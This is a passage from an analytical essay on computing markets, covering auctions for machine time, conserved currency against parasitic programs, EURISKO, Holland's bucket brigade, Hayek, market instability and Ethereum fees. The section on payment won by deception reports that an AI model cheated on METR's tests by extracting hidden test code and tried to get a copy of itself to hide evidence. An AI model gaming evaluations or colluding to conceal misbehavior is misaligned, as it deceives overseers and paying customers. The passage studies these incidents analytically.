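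These results show that a market can run on real machines with modest overhead and divide them roughly as its funders intended. They don't show that it beats a central scheduler, because the efficiency test had only one job and the other tests compared machine time with money. Waldspurger and colleagues describe earlier simulations by Ferguson and others in which a market matched traditional scheduling methods and often beat them, but those simulations covered only nine identical machines running separate jobs.

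Spawn's designers came to doubt its auctions because every bidder had to exchange messages with every machine it bid on, and prices swung even when demand was steady. They proposed dividing each machine's time among programs in proportion to their incomes, so that programs with incomes of 3, 2 and 1 would get a half, a third and a sixth of the time. This still uses money to set priorities but drops the bidding, which brings it close to the proportional-share scheduling that Lai criticized.

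### Strategic bidding on Mirage

The best evidence of how people behave in such a market comes from Mirage, which allocated 148 wireless sensors on the ceiling of Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley. People, not programs, placed the bids for research projects across the United States. They could request, for example, any 64 sensors for four consecutive hours at some point in the next day. Mirage repeatedly auctioned sensor time up to three days ahead, and winners paid what they had bid.

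Intel gave each outside project 1,000 credits and its own two users 2,000 each. The credits winners paid went back to all the projects in fixed proportions, which rewarded those that stayed away at busy times. To discourage hoarding, Mirage took 5 percent of a project's savings every four hours and redistributed those credits as well.

Ng analyzed the first four months, from December 2004 to April 2005, when 11 projects used about 312,000 sensor-hours. Bids varied enormously, and prices rose exponentially in the two weeks before major conference deadlines. A fixed quota would not have responded to these changes in how urgently people needed the sensors.

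Some users also learned to manipulate the auction. When few others were bidding, they offered only 1 or 2 credits. At first everyone could see the bids, so a few people stayed online and raised their own just enough to win. Others exploited the schedule by asking for short periods. When all three days were full, only one new hour came up for sale at a time, so a request for 32 hours had to wait until 32 hours were free. Users who wanted less time could take those hours first, and the longer request might never succeed. Mirage's operators responded by hiding the bids and changing the schedule so that short requests no longer had this advantage.

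A more elaborate trick used several bids at once. Mirage considered bids in order of their value per sensor per hour. In April 2005 one user wanted all 97 sensors of one type, and a rival submitted three smaller bids:

| Bidder | Sensors | Hours | Total bid | Bid per sensor-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 97 | 32 | 1,590 | 0.51 |
| Rival | 40 | 4 | 130 | 0.81 |
| Rival | 24 | 4 | 5 | 0.05 |
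| Rival | 33 | 4 | 1 | 0.01 |

The rival's bid for 40 sensors ranked first. That left 57 sensors, too few for the first user's request, so the rival's two tiny bids took the rest. The rival got all 97 sensors for four hours for 136 credits. At the first user's rate, they would have cost about 199 credits.

The manipulation is more worrying because most of these users knew each other and the credits were not real money. Strangers competing for real money would have more reason to try it. But Ng and his colleagues knew from the start that Mirage's auction rewarded people for bidding less than they were willing to pay. They used it because they had no suitable auction that was both fast and free of this problem. The known method that makes honest bidding the best strategy for such combinations, and also finds the most valuable allocation, can take far too long to compute.

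Ng concluded that auctions could deliver much more value than proportional shares if designers removed the incentives to manipulate them. The data from Mirage support the point about manipulation better than the claim about value. They show that needs differed and changed, but Mirage never ran a rival method on the same requests.

### Google's quota auction

Google tried a market among its own engineering teams, which Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2025) describe in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*. The experiment is much older than the date suggests, since the newest work the paper cites is from 2008. The auction sold long-term quotas of processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters of machines, and didn't decide which job ran next.

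Teams received budget dollars and could buy from Google or trade with each other. Each team listed the bundles it would accept, such as the same processors and memory in either of two clusters, and the most it would pay. Software then ran a *clock auction*. It started from a minimum price for each resource, added up what the teams would buy at those prices, and raised the price of anything in short supply. It repeated the last two steps until demand no longer exceeded supply. Every winner paid the same price per unit of a given resource. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, the auction took a few minutes.

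Google kept a strong influence over the result by setting minimum prices high in crowded clusters and low in underused ones. Over six auctions in several months, most of the teams' bids were for space in underused clusters, and most of their offers to sell were in crowded ones. Some large teams sold their space in crowded clusters and moved. Others paid a large premium to stay because rebuilding their software to run elsewhere would have been expensive.

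This is good evidence for Miller and Drexler's argument about local knowledge, even inside a single company. Google's managers would have struggled to learn how hard it would be for each team to move, but the teams knew and could act on it. Stokely and colleagues report significant improvements in overall use of the machines, but they don't describe a comparison with clusters that stayed outside the market.

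The teams' bids reflected more than what the machines were worth to them. In the last three auctions, the typical gap between a winner's bid and the final price fell from 0.9 percent to less than 0.1 percent. The trading website showed provisional prices during the bidding, so many teams may have been bidding near the current price. Some teams also began looking for chances to buy in one auction and sell at a profit in the next. This led Google to redesign its internal budgeting to discourage hoarding and inflated requests.

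### Quotas, price tiers and the end of spot bidding

Quotas remain a standard way to divide large clusters. *Kant* (2025) describes a scheduler for AI clusters that gives each group of users a separate quota for each model of GPU. The scheduler has two modes, only one of which lets groups borrow quota that others aren't using. A job that fits its group's quota still waits if no suitable GPU is free.

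Fixed quotas can waste a lot of capacity. *DeepShare* (2026) reports on a week in a university cluster whose managers had divided its 219 GPUs into 12 parts with monthly quotas. On average, the GPUs used 19.8 percent of their computing capacity. Groups submitted bursts of work during the day, used up their quotas while jobs were still waiting, and then left their share idle until the next burst. Studies of commercial clusters have found GPU use of 25 to 52 percent. Some of this capacity is idle because demand is low at night, and no allocation method would fill it unless people moved their work. Where jobs are waiting while machines are idle, letting groups borrow quota solves part of the problem without prices.

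AI companies publish little about how they divide computing power among their own researchers, but they do publish how they sell it. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports that most major providers offer two or three levels of service at fixed prices rather than taking bids, and that customers who pay more go first when the system is busy.

Cloud companies did try bidding. In December 2009 Amazon introduced Spot Instances, machines rented from its spare capacity. All Things Distributed's *Expanding the Cloud* (2009) presented them as giving customers more control over their costs. In the original system, according to *Analyzing AWS Spot Instance Pricing*, customers stated the most they would pay, and Amazon served the highest bidders. It recalculated the price periodically and shut down any machine whose customer had bid less than the new price. Customers couldn't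 see each other's bids, so they had to devise their own strategies for keeping their machines running.

Amazon dropped this model in November 2017. Its cloud division, AWS, announced in *Amazon EC2 Spot introduces new pricing model* (2017) that prices would follow long-term trends in supply and demand, and that customers no longer had to understand spot markets or bidding. Chelupati and Pary write in *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model* that the new prices change over days and weeks and are typically 70 to 90 percent below the regular rate. These are a seller's descriptions of its own product, but the change fits Shneidman and colleagues' warning that people may prefer an easier system to a more precise one.

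### New auctions for AI computing

Software could do that work for customers. Harris and colleagues propose an auction for *inference*, the computing that a trained model does to answer requests. Each user bids for a place near the front of the queue. A user with many requests can set a budget instead, and a program adjusts the bids so the money lasts.

Many requests begin with the same long text, such as a company's standard instructions, and a server that handles them one after another processes that text only once. The auction keeps such requests together and ranks each group by its average bid, because simply serving the highest bidder first would waste computation.

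Suppose three requests with the same opening text carry bids of 9, 2 and 1, and an unrelated request carries a bid of 5. The group is ranked by its average bid, 4, so the unrelated request goes first despite the bid of 9. Its owner pays for the loss this causes the others. Each of the three moves back one place out of a possible three and so loses a third of its bid's value, for a total of 3 + 0.67 + 0.33 = 4. The owner therefore pays 4 for a first place worth 5. As in a second-price auction, users do best within each round by bidding what faster service is worth to them.

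In tests on a working server, this auction increased the total value to users by 12 to 18.6 percent when the values of requests were unrelated, and by up to 100 percent when they were related. Average waiting times hardly changed. Ranking requests by bid alone would have produced more value by this measure, which counts only places in the queue, but it made the average wait up to 12 times as long. The tests compared the auction with a server that ignored bids, so the gain over today's price tiers would probably be smaller. The tests also had no paying customers, who might find tricks like those on Mirage.

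Other recent designs auction tasks instead of computing power. In *Agora* (2026), AI agents compete for parts of a larger job, and the system calculates a bid for each agent from its confidence, price and speed. To do this, the system must send every eligible agent an extra question about every part, so a job with 20 parts and five eligible agents needs 100 questions before any work starts. *IEMAS* (2026) matches clients with agents through a double auction. Because nobody knows in advance how long an AI model will take or how good its answer will be, the platform first has to predict both. The market therefore depends on a central forecast, the kind of central knowledge that Miller and Drexler hoped prices would replace.

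*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) studies agents that buy a task in progress, do the next step, and sell the result to another agent. It builds on a 2020 proof by Chang and colleagues that second-price auctions can lead such agents to the best overall plan. The proof assumes each agent maximizes only its profit on the current sale. An agent that plans several sales ahead may gain by bidding more or less than the task is worth to it.

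Some designs with similar names don't allocate computing power. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a "token auction" in which several AI models bid to influence the next word or part of a word in a text they are writing together. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) proposes an auction among companies that sell access to AI models at different prices and with different amounts of computing per answer. It tests the market in simulation with several current models and leaves a trial with real customers to future work.

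## Does conserved money stop programs from rewarding themselves?

Schedulers and auctions can divide machine time well only if the claims on it reflect useful work. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO used rules of thumb, or *heuristics*, to find new ideas in subjects such as number theory, chip design and war games. Heuristics also scored one another's worth on a scale up to 1,000, and a higher score brought more processing time, so the claims on machine time came from inside the program.

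Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that one of the first heuristics the program created soon had almost the highest possible score. At first he could not work out why. The heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a high-scoring conjecture, so it earned credit for each one without contributing to any of them.

*Comparative Ecology* treats the heuristic as a parasite, a program that consumes resources and returns nothing of value. Lenat found such tricks particularly hard to prevent, because heuristics could change any part of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally put a small amount of code in a layer that the heuristics could not modify.

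He also supervised the system by hand. While EURISKO was designing fleets for a war game tournament, he reviewed its results after every 12 hours or so of running, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. When the fleet won, he claimed about 60 percent of the credit and gave EURISKO the rest.

### Frozen judges and kickbacks

Miller and Drexler objected that a protected layer stops parasites only if it contains every heuristic that gives out scores, because other heuristics can evolve to exploit any that stay outside. But heuristics inside the layer can no longer improve. Suppose a protected heuristic rates chip designs by how few components they use, and EURISKO then discovers that wire length matters more. It could still produce designs with shorter wires, but no heuristic could change the rating to favor them. Lenat built EURISKO partly because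 the judging heuristics in his earlier program, AM, could not evolve. A protected layer brings back much of that restriction.

A simpler remedy would forbid heuristics to raise their own scores, but two heuristics could then raise each other's. *Comparative Ecology* also describes a less obvious problem, the *kickback*. Suppose one heuristic, the judge, tends to rate another one highly. If the second heuristic passes some of its processing time back to the judge, the judge will make more ratings, and many of them will favor the second heuristic. This can happen without any change in how the judge rates heuristics, and nobody has to plan it, because any heuristic that happens to pass time to a favorable judge will get more resources and spread. To ban kickbacks, the system would have to recognize every such loop, including those that run through a dozen other heuristics.

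### The conservation argument

Miller and Drexler proposed replacing scores with *conserved currency*, money that programs can pass on but cannot create. Each heuristic would pay for its processing time and for help from other heuristics, and would charge for its own services. Unlike giving a high score, making a payment leaves a heuristic with less money.

Suppose two programs do nothing except reward each other. If each gives the other 10 points per step, both have gained 100 points after ten steps, and their claim on the processor keeps growing. Now suppose they use money instead, hold 20 units between them, and each pay 1 unit per step for processing. Paying each other doesn't change their total, but paying for processing lowers it by 2 every step, so after ten steps they have no money left and stop.

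The same reasoning applies to a group of any size. If a group starts with *M* units, pays *c* per step for processing and receives *y* per step from outside, then after *t* steps it has

*M* + (*y* − *c*) × *t*

Payments within the group cancel out, because each one adds to one member's balance what it takes from another's. If *y* is less than *c*, the group runs out of money after *M*/(*c* − *y*) steps. With an outside income of 1.5 per step, the two programs would last 40 steps instead of ten. Nobody has to find the group or understand what its members are doing, which is why Miller and Drexler compare the rule to a conservation law in physics. Abandoned programs that refer to each other in a loop lose their storage for the same reason.

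The result depends on how the money programs pay for processing returns to the system. If the machine returned every fee to the program that paid it, the two programs could run forever. *Comparative Ecology* therefore leaves this decision to funders outside the system, who pay only for finished results. Like Lenat's protected layer, the funders are judges that the heuristics cannot change, but the funders do not dictate how heuristics judge each other's unfinished work. A heuristic can use any method to invest in others, but it will lose its money if the investments never lead to something a funder wants. In a market connected to the human economy, the funders are ultimately people buying software services.

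Conserved money alone would not have stopped Lenat's parasite, though. In the market version of EURISKO, the creators of a heuristic share the royalties it earns. Suppose a heuristic earns 6 units from outside customers and has two creators, who get 3 each. If a parasite adds its name to the list of creators, all three get 2. The total is still 6, so nobody has created any money, and the parasite makes a profit as long as its costs are below 2. The real creators are safe only if encapsulation prevents the parasite from altering their agreement.

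Encapsulation would also have dealt with another odd heuristic in EURISKO, a rule to eliminate all machine-made heuristics because they were supposedly terrible. EURISKO eliminated this rule among the first.

Kickbacks also remain possible when a program spends someone else's money. Suppose a purchasing program pays 5 units of its client's money for a service it could have bought for 3, and the seller secretly returns 1. The purchasing program gains 1, the seller earns 1 more than the normal price, and the client loses 2. The accounts balance, and the client will find out only by comparing prices.

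### Holland's bucket brigade

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, used a similar kind of money to help programs learn. His *classifier systems* consist of many if-then rules that respond to their environment and to each other's messages. When a system earns a reward, it has to work out which earlier rules made the reward possible. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) treats each rule as a middleman that buys from the rules before it and sells to those after it.

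Each rule has a *strength*, which works like a bank balance. When a rule's conditions are met, it bids

bid = *c* × specificity × strength

where *c* is a constant such as 1/8, and specificity measures how much information the rule's conditions require. The highest bidders act, and each pays its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it. Rewards from the environment bring new money into the system.

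Suppose every rule bids a tenth of its strength. Rule A sets up a situation in which rule B can act and earn a reward of 50, and both start with a strength of 100. On the first run, A pays 10 to its suppliers and receives 10 from B, so it stays at 100. B pays 10, receives 50 and rises to 140. On the second run, B bids 14, and A rises to 104. The reward has begun to reach A through B's higher bid.

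A rule that acts *n* steps before the reward gains strength only after about *n* repetitions. Holland expected more general rules to shorten this delay. A "going home" rule, for example, could stay active throughout a trip. It would share in the reward on arrival and, the next time, pay more to whichever rule started the trip.

The bucket brigade works against one kind of parasite. Suppose B needs both a message and a particular situation before it can act, and a parasite sends the message without setting up the situation. The parasite pays its bid every time, but B often doesn't act and so pays it nothing. The parasite's strength falls until it can no longer outbid other rules.

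Another kind of parasite can profit because all the rules active when a reward arrives share it equally. Suppose four rules earn a reward of 60 and receive 15 each. If a fifth rule becomes active at the same moment and interferes with them, lowering the reward to 50, each rule receives 10. The fifth rule profits if it bid less than 10, although the system as a whole earns 10 less.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, identify this sharing as a basic flaw in Holland's design. The rules do not create money, but no rule has a clear right to the reward. They add that classifier systems never linked rules into long chains that solved interesting problems.

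### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum, a researcher at NEC, set out to fix this with an artificial economy named Hayek, after the economist. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum 1999) reports that an early version learned to solve a standard stacking puzzle of any size, but needed rewards for partial progress. The version that Baum and Durdanovic describe did not need them. It follows three rules, for which they cite Miller and Drexler: everything has an owner, programs trade only voluntarily, and trades conserve money.

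Hayek gives the whole puzzle to one program at a time. It works as follows:

1. Each program works out what it would do next and how valuable the resulting position would be. It bids that value, or all its money if it has less.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the current owner and becomes the new owner.
3. The new owner makes its moves and collects any reward from the puzzle.
4. Hayek holds another auction, and the owner receives the winning bid. An owner that wants to keep the puzzle can outbid everyone else at no cost, because it pays itself.

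Suppose three programs buy the puzzle in turn for 3, 5 and 7, and the last one solves it for a reward of 8. Their profits are 2, 2 and 1. To buy the puzzle just before the last program and resell it unchanged, a parasite would have to bid more than 7. The last program would still pay only 7, so the parasite would lose money. A new program can profit only by making the puzzle's position more valuable or by reaching the same position more cheaply.

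A program that grows rich enough creates slightly altered copies of itself, gives them starting money and takes a share of their profits. All programs pay a small tax on the computing they use. Hayek removes any program whose wealth falls below its starting money.

Baum and Durdanovic started with random programs and trained them on a version of Blocks World, in which the player copies a stack of colored blocks by moving one block at a time and earns a reward only for a complete copy. Their system, Hayek, learned to solve almost all random puzzles with stacks of 200 blocks, while rival learning methods managed stacks of at most 8. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

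The comparison is only with other programs that had to learn the task. A planning program that was given the goal in advance had already solved a simpler stacking problem with 100 blocks. The neural network that managed 8 blocks used a hand-written function that counted the blocks that were already correct, as Hayek did in some runs. However, the other learning programs had an easier version of the puzzle, in which they did not have to detect when they had finished.

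The best evidence for conserving money comes from runs in which Baum and Durdanovic broke Hayek's rules. When they let programs create money, the programs learned to exploit any available loophole instead of solving hard puzzles. When taxes drained money too quickly, the economy collapsed into essentially random programs. In other runs, they picked each auction's winner by a lottery that favored higher bids, and Hayek never solved a puzzle with more than six blocks. So the economy needed both conserved money and secure ownership, at least on these puzzles.

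In Hayek, the winning program pays what it bid, so programs have a reason to guess their rivals' bids. The 2020 proof by Chang and colleagues covers a similar chain of sales in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. That rule removes the reason to guess, as long as no program plans beyond the current sale.

### Payment won by deception

The reward in Blocks World goes only to a player that has copied the stack. Most customers can't check what they buy that thoroughly, and conserved money doesn't help them. If a program tricks a customer into paying 10 units for worthless work, the units move from the customer to the program, so money is still conserved. The formula for a group's money counts this as outside income, just like payment for honest work. A group of parasites can last as long as it keeps finding customers to deceive.

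EURISKO's success in the war game shows how easily a program searching for reward can find flaws in the way an outside judge awards it. Under the tournament's rules, a hit cut a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 99 would fall to 10. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, and the ship could fight on as before. Lenat says such designs exploited loopholes in the rules and taught little about real naval warfare. That didn't bother him, because he only wanted to win the tournament, but a navy that had paid for a better ship design would have wasted its money.

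AI models now find loopholes of this kind in tests of their own abilities. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about METR's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

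The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and it thinks the wording of its instructions may have affected how often the model cheated. Still, a customer who paid for every passed test would have paid for the ability in the bottom row, which is more than 20 times the estimate in the top row. No ledger could have shown the difference, because every payment would have been genuine.

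Secure foundations could prevent some of this cheating. METR's definition of cheating covers both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods that the task forbids. If the tests were properly encapsulated, a model could not read their source code. But a machine cannot enforce a ban on a method unless it can recognize that method, which requires some understanding of the task.

### What wary buyers would need

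Miller and Drexler relied on wary buyers and paid testers to discourage deception. Whether this works depends mainly on how often those buyers and testers catch cheating.

Suppose a buyer pays 10 units for a piece of software. Honest work costs the seller 6, for a profit of 4. Faking the work costs 1, and the seller gets nothing if the buyer notices. If the buyer catches a fraction *q* of fakes, a cheat's average profit is 9 − 10*q*, which is more than 4 whenever *q* is below one half. So a buyer that checks every purchase but catches only 40 percent of fakes will still attract cheats.

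A performance bond, which the seller loses when caught cheating, can make up for weak checks. If the checks catch a share *q* of fakes, the bond has to be larger than (5 − 10*q*)/*q* units to make honesty more profitable than cheating. That is 2.5 units if the checks catch 40 percent of fakes, 40 units at 10 percent, and 490 units at 1 percent. Few honest newcomers could afford to deposit 490 units to sell something for 10. The calculation also assumes that no honest work fails the checks.

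The chance of getting caught may also fall over time. If successful programs make altered copies of themselves, checks that catch only clumsy cheats will leave the skillful ones to multiply. METR has a similar worry about training AI models. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring because the model cheated fairly openly, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

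Paid testers can spread the cost of a careful check among many buyers. This works well when a seller provides the same service to everyone, but an AI agent may do a different job for each customer, so its past record is a weaker guide to the next job. Testers also need to be independent of the sellers. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication because METR had received confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it also warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Using one copy of a model to check another is also risky. OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior.

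According to METR, an ordinary test before release cannot show whether a model has merely become better at evading monitoring. Finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. In an agoric system, encapsulation would block this kind of access unless the seller agreed. Buyers could refuse to deal with sellers that kept testers out, but this would matter only if they had enough other sellers to choose from.

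## Do markets of fast programs stay stable?

Prices in a market may swing too widely for anyone to plan around them, even if the money is genuine and buyers check everything they pay for. Miller and Drexler drew much of their confidence in prices from human markets, but three of Spawn's developers, Bernardo Huberman, Tad Hogg and Jeffrey Kephart, had reason to doubt that these were a safe guide. Waldspurger and colleagues point out in the Spawn paper that people vary enormously in their opinions and in how they make decisions, which may help to steady human economies. Programs on a network may vary much less, and many could be copies that follow the same rule. They also decide far faster than people, using information that is already out of date when it arrives.

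Suppose 100 programs share two identical machines, and each program moves to whichever machine was less busy in the latest report. The report shows 60 programs on the first machine and 40 on the second. If only ten of the 60 check the report before the next one comes out, those ten move and each machine has 50 programs. If all 60 check it, they all move, and the second machine has 100 programs. After the next report, all 100 move to the first machine.

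### Choosing between two machines

Huberman and Hogg described this behavior with an equation in 1988, in the same book as the agoric papers. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, restate it. If *f* is the share of programs using the first machine, then

d*f*/d*t* = −α × (*f* − ρ)

where

ρ = ½ × [1 + erf((*G*₁ − *G*₂)/2σ)]

- α is the *re-evaluation rate*, the average number of times a program reconsiders its choice per unit of time.
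- ρ is the probability that a program chooses the first machine when it reconsiders.
- *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the payoffs from using the two machines, which depend on how many programs use each.
- σ is the *uncertainty*, the typical size of the errors in programs' estimates of the payoffs.
- τ is the *delay*. Programs work out ρ from the value of *f* at time *t* − τ, not its current value.

The function erf is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. ρ is one half when the payoffs are equal and approaches 1 as the first machine's advantage grows. If σ is small, even a slight advantage attracts almost every program that reconsiders.

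In Youssefmir and Huberman's main example, the first machine's payoff is 4 + 7*f* − 5.333*f*² and the second's is 4 + 3*f*, with α = 1 and σ = 0.25. The payoffs are equal when 75 percent of programs use the first machine. Because programs make errors, the steady share is about 70 percent.

Whether the programs stay at that split depends on the delay. Near it, each rise of 1 percentage point in *f* lowers ρ by about 3.4 points. A small disturbance changes over time as e^(λ*t*), where

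λ + 1 + 3.4 × e^(−λτ) = 0

The split is stable if every solution for λ has a negative real part, because disturbances then fade. At the boundary, λ = *i*ω, which describes a wave of constant size. Setting the real and imaginary parts of the equation to zero gives 3.4 × cos(ωτ) = −1 and 3.4 × sin(ωτ) = ω. The smallest delay that satisfies both is about 0.57. With a delay of 0.5, the programs return to the 70 percent split after a disturbance. With a delay of 0.6, they begin to oscillate around it.

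Much longer delays produce much larger swings. Almost every program acts on the old information before anything newer arrives, so the first machine's share is roughly the value of ρ for its share one delay earlier. Starting at 60 percent, the share goes to 91, 1, 56 and 95 percent, and then almost zero.

The limit of 0.57 applies to the delay multiplied by the re-evaluation rate. If information takes a tenth of a second to arrive, programs that reconsider once a second are at 0.1, well within the limit. Programs that reconsider ten times a second are at 1, and they oscillate. A stable network could therefore become unstable just because its owners installed faster programs.

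Less accurate programs can be steadier. If σ rises from 0.25 to 1 in this example, the programs settle at about 62 percent however long the delay is. Their average payoff is only about 2 percent lower than it would be if both machines gave the same payoff. *Beliefs and Cooperation* reports a similar effect in a related model of agents deciding whether to cooperate. Long delays with little uncertainty made the equilibrium unstable, and more uncertainty or more variety among the agents made it stable again.

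According to *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013), Kephart, Hogg and Huberman showed in 1989 that the equation agrees with simulations. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real networks behave this way. Delay isn't always harmful. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that delayed responses by an institution can destabilize a population of agents, but it cites earlier work in which systems remain stable despite delay, and concludes that the effect depends on the model.

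The equation has no prices, though the payoffs could include them. A price that rises with demand would make a crowded machine even less attractive. Programs would then respond more sharply to crowding, and the oscillation would begin at a shorter delay. So prices don't necessarily prevent this kind of instability, and prices based on old information could make it worse.

### Prices in Spawn

Spawn's developers measured prices on a working network. In one experiment, three jobs competed for six machines while money entered the system at 6 cents per second. If the six auctions collected money as fast as it came in, each machine would cost an average of 1 cent per second. The measured average was 0.98 cents, with typical fluctuations of about 13 percent.

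Prices also responded sensibly to new demand. The price had settled at 0.33 cents per second with two jobs of equal income when a third job arrived with as much income as the other two combined. The third job won its first slice of time after 75 seconds, and the price soon settled at 0.67 cents per second.

Prices were less even when each machine could communicate only with its neighbors. Well-funded programs gathered in one part of the network and their poorer helpers in another, so identical machines had different prices. The developers removed these differences by having each program fund only its helpers on the cheapest machines. But larger networks took longer to even out. In simulations with 16 machines, the differences in what the auctions had earned fell to about 13 percent of the average within 25 time slices. With 64 machines, they were still about 25 percent after 50 slices.

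The least stable prices came from a single auction with three bidders, whose bids rose by $1, $2 and $3 per round, much as on Drexler and Miller's escalators. The price averaged $6 but kept moving between $3 and $8, even though the bidders and their incomes never changed. The outcome also depended on how the auction broke ties. Drexler and Miller had assumed many similar bids when they calculated a steady price, and three bidders were too few for that.

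Spawn's results are encouraging, but its experiments didn't test the conditions that worried Huberman and Hogg. Most of the experiments on real machines used 60-second slices, and a message crosses a local network in a small fraction of that time. Spawn's programs therefore made decisions slowly and with up-to-date information by the standards of the two-machine model.

### Rewarding variety

Hogg and Huberman proposed a remedy in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991). Each program chooses a strategy as well as a machine. Some strategies use older information than others, and some favor one machine. From time to time a program reconsiders its strategy, and its chance of choosing each strategy equals that strategy's share of the total payoff. If 10 percent of programs use a strategy and together earn 15 percent of the payoff, 15 percent of the programs that reconsider will choose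 it, so it will spread.

This helps because a program that moves at a different time from the others often finds a less busy machine. Its strategy earns more and spreads, until the programs no longer all move together.

Youssefmir and Huberman illustrate the effect with 100 strategies whose delays range from 5 to 45. At first, 99 percent of programs use the strategy with a delay of 5, almost nine times the limit in the example above, and their choices are chaotic. The oscillations die out as other strategies spread. Any one of these delays would cause oscillation if every program used it, so the stability comes from the variety.

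The remedy assumes that programs can detect which strategies are doing well and are free to switch to them. It also needs a variety of strategies. An agoric system might meet the first condition through profit, since successful programs would make more copies of themselves. But if most owners bought the same bidding program, there would be few other strategies to spread.

Even with enough variety, the stability doesn't last. When Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 separate programs, long calm periods alternated with bursts of instability. While the system is calm, every strategy earns about the same, so nothing rewards variety and the mix of strategies drifts at random until the programs start to oscillate again. Strategies that differ from the majority then earn more, which restores the calm.

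Changing strategies faster does not get rid of the bursts. In a simulation with 2,000 programs and three strategies, bursts died down sooner but happened more often when programs reconsidered their strategies more frequently.

### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum offers evidence from a large market with real money. It did not adopt the escalating fees that Finlay proposed. Since August 2021 a formula has set a *base fee* for each unit of gas, Ethereum's measure of computation. Users pay the base fee and can add a tip for the operator who puts their transaction in a block. Ethereum destroys the base fee, so operators can't profit by creating fake demand to raise it.

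After each block, the formula changes the base fee from *b* to

*b* × [1 + *d* × (*g* − *T*/2)/(*T*/2)]

Here *g* is the gas used in the block and *T* is the most a block can hold. The target is *T*/2, a half-full block. The step size *d* is 0.125, so the fee rises 12.5 percent after a full block and falls by the same percentage after an empty one.

Suppose every user will pay up to 30 gwei per unit of gas (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency), and there are enough users to fill every block. If the fee is 29, the next block is full and the fee rises to 32.6. Nobody will pay that, so the following block is empty and the fee falls to 28.5. Everyone then returns, and the cycle repeats. The fee stays fairly close to 30, but the blocks alternate between full and empty.

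*Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the formula mathematically, with users who differ in how much they will pay. It proves that the fee settles down if the step size is small enough. With larger steps the fee can become chaotic, meaning that two almost identical starting fees may lead to very different paths. Higher demand or different valuations among users can have the same effect. The fee still stays within limits, but blocks can swing between full and empty.

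Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues found this pattern in Ethereum's records from August 2021 (*Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon*, 2021). Over 450 blocks with fairly steady demand, the base fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei while blocks swung between empty and full.

The same step size was too small for a sudden rush. On August 14, when buyers were probably competing for a new release of digital collectibles, the average price users offered rose from 41 gwei to 207 and then to 1,360 within two blocks. Rising 12.5 percent per block, a base fee of 40 gwei would need 30 full blocks in a row to reach 1,360. In the meantime, users competed through tips, and one operator earned 45.6 ether for a block when 2 was normal.

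A smaller step would reduce the ordinary swings but make the response to a rush even slower. Reijsbergen and colleagues therefore proposed a step size that stays small while demand is steady and grows when demand jumps. It reduced the swings in their simulations and responded faster to rushes, though they don't claim it is the best possible rule.

Ethereum's average block size is much steadier than the size of its individual blocks. *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (2022) argues that the fee is chaotic under almost all realistic conditions, but that average block size stays close to the target and slightly above it. The small excess arises because a 12.5 percent rise followed by a 12.5 percent fall leaves the fee 1.6 percent lower. If every block were either full or empty, about 53 percent would have to be full to keep the fee level, and the average block would be 6 percent above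 the target. The measured average was about 2 percent above it just after Ethereum changed how it produces blocks in 2022. A steady average is enough for an operator limiting the network's total load, but it doesn't help a user who needs a transaction included in the next block.

### Bidding programs that adjust themselves

More recent work considers programs that adjust their own bids. *Autobidders* buy online advertising for companies and are designed to get as much value as possible while keeping the return on spending above a minimum. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) proves that their bids can become chaotic. When autobidders adjust their bids in separate steps, chaos can occur in very simple markets, but only if the steps are large. When they adjust continuously, the proof doesn't depend on large steps. It shows that a market of autobidders can imitate systems already known to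 be chaotic, such as a particular electronic circuit.

These proofs show that chaos is possible, not that advertising markets are chaotic today. That possibility weakens the safeguard of simulating a market before letting programs trade in it, because in a chaotic market a tiny error in the starting conditions can make a long forecast useless.

Prices may hardly move when capacity is plentiful. *Do Rollups Self-Organize?* (2026) simulates learning agents that buy data space on Ethereum for *rollups*, services that process transactions elsewhere and record them on Ethereum in bulk. This space has its own automatic fee, which rises when rollups use more than a target amount. At the demand recorded in 2024, the largest rollups used about 1.3 units per block in the simulation, against a target of three. The fee stayed at its minimum, so it was stable but gave the agents almost no reason to use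 less space, and each agent did best by buying space in every block. The researchers had to multiply demand to put the fee rule under stress.

### How much running time a budget buys

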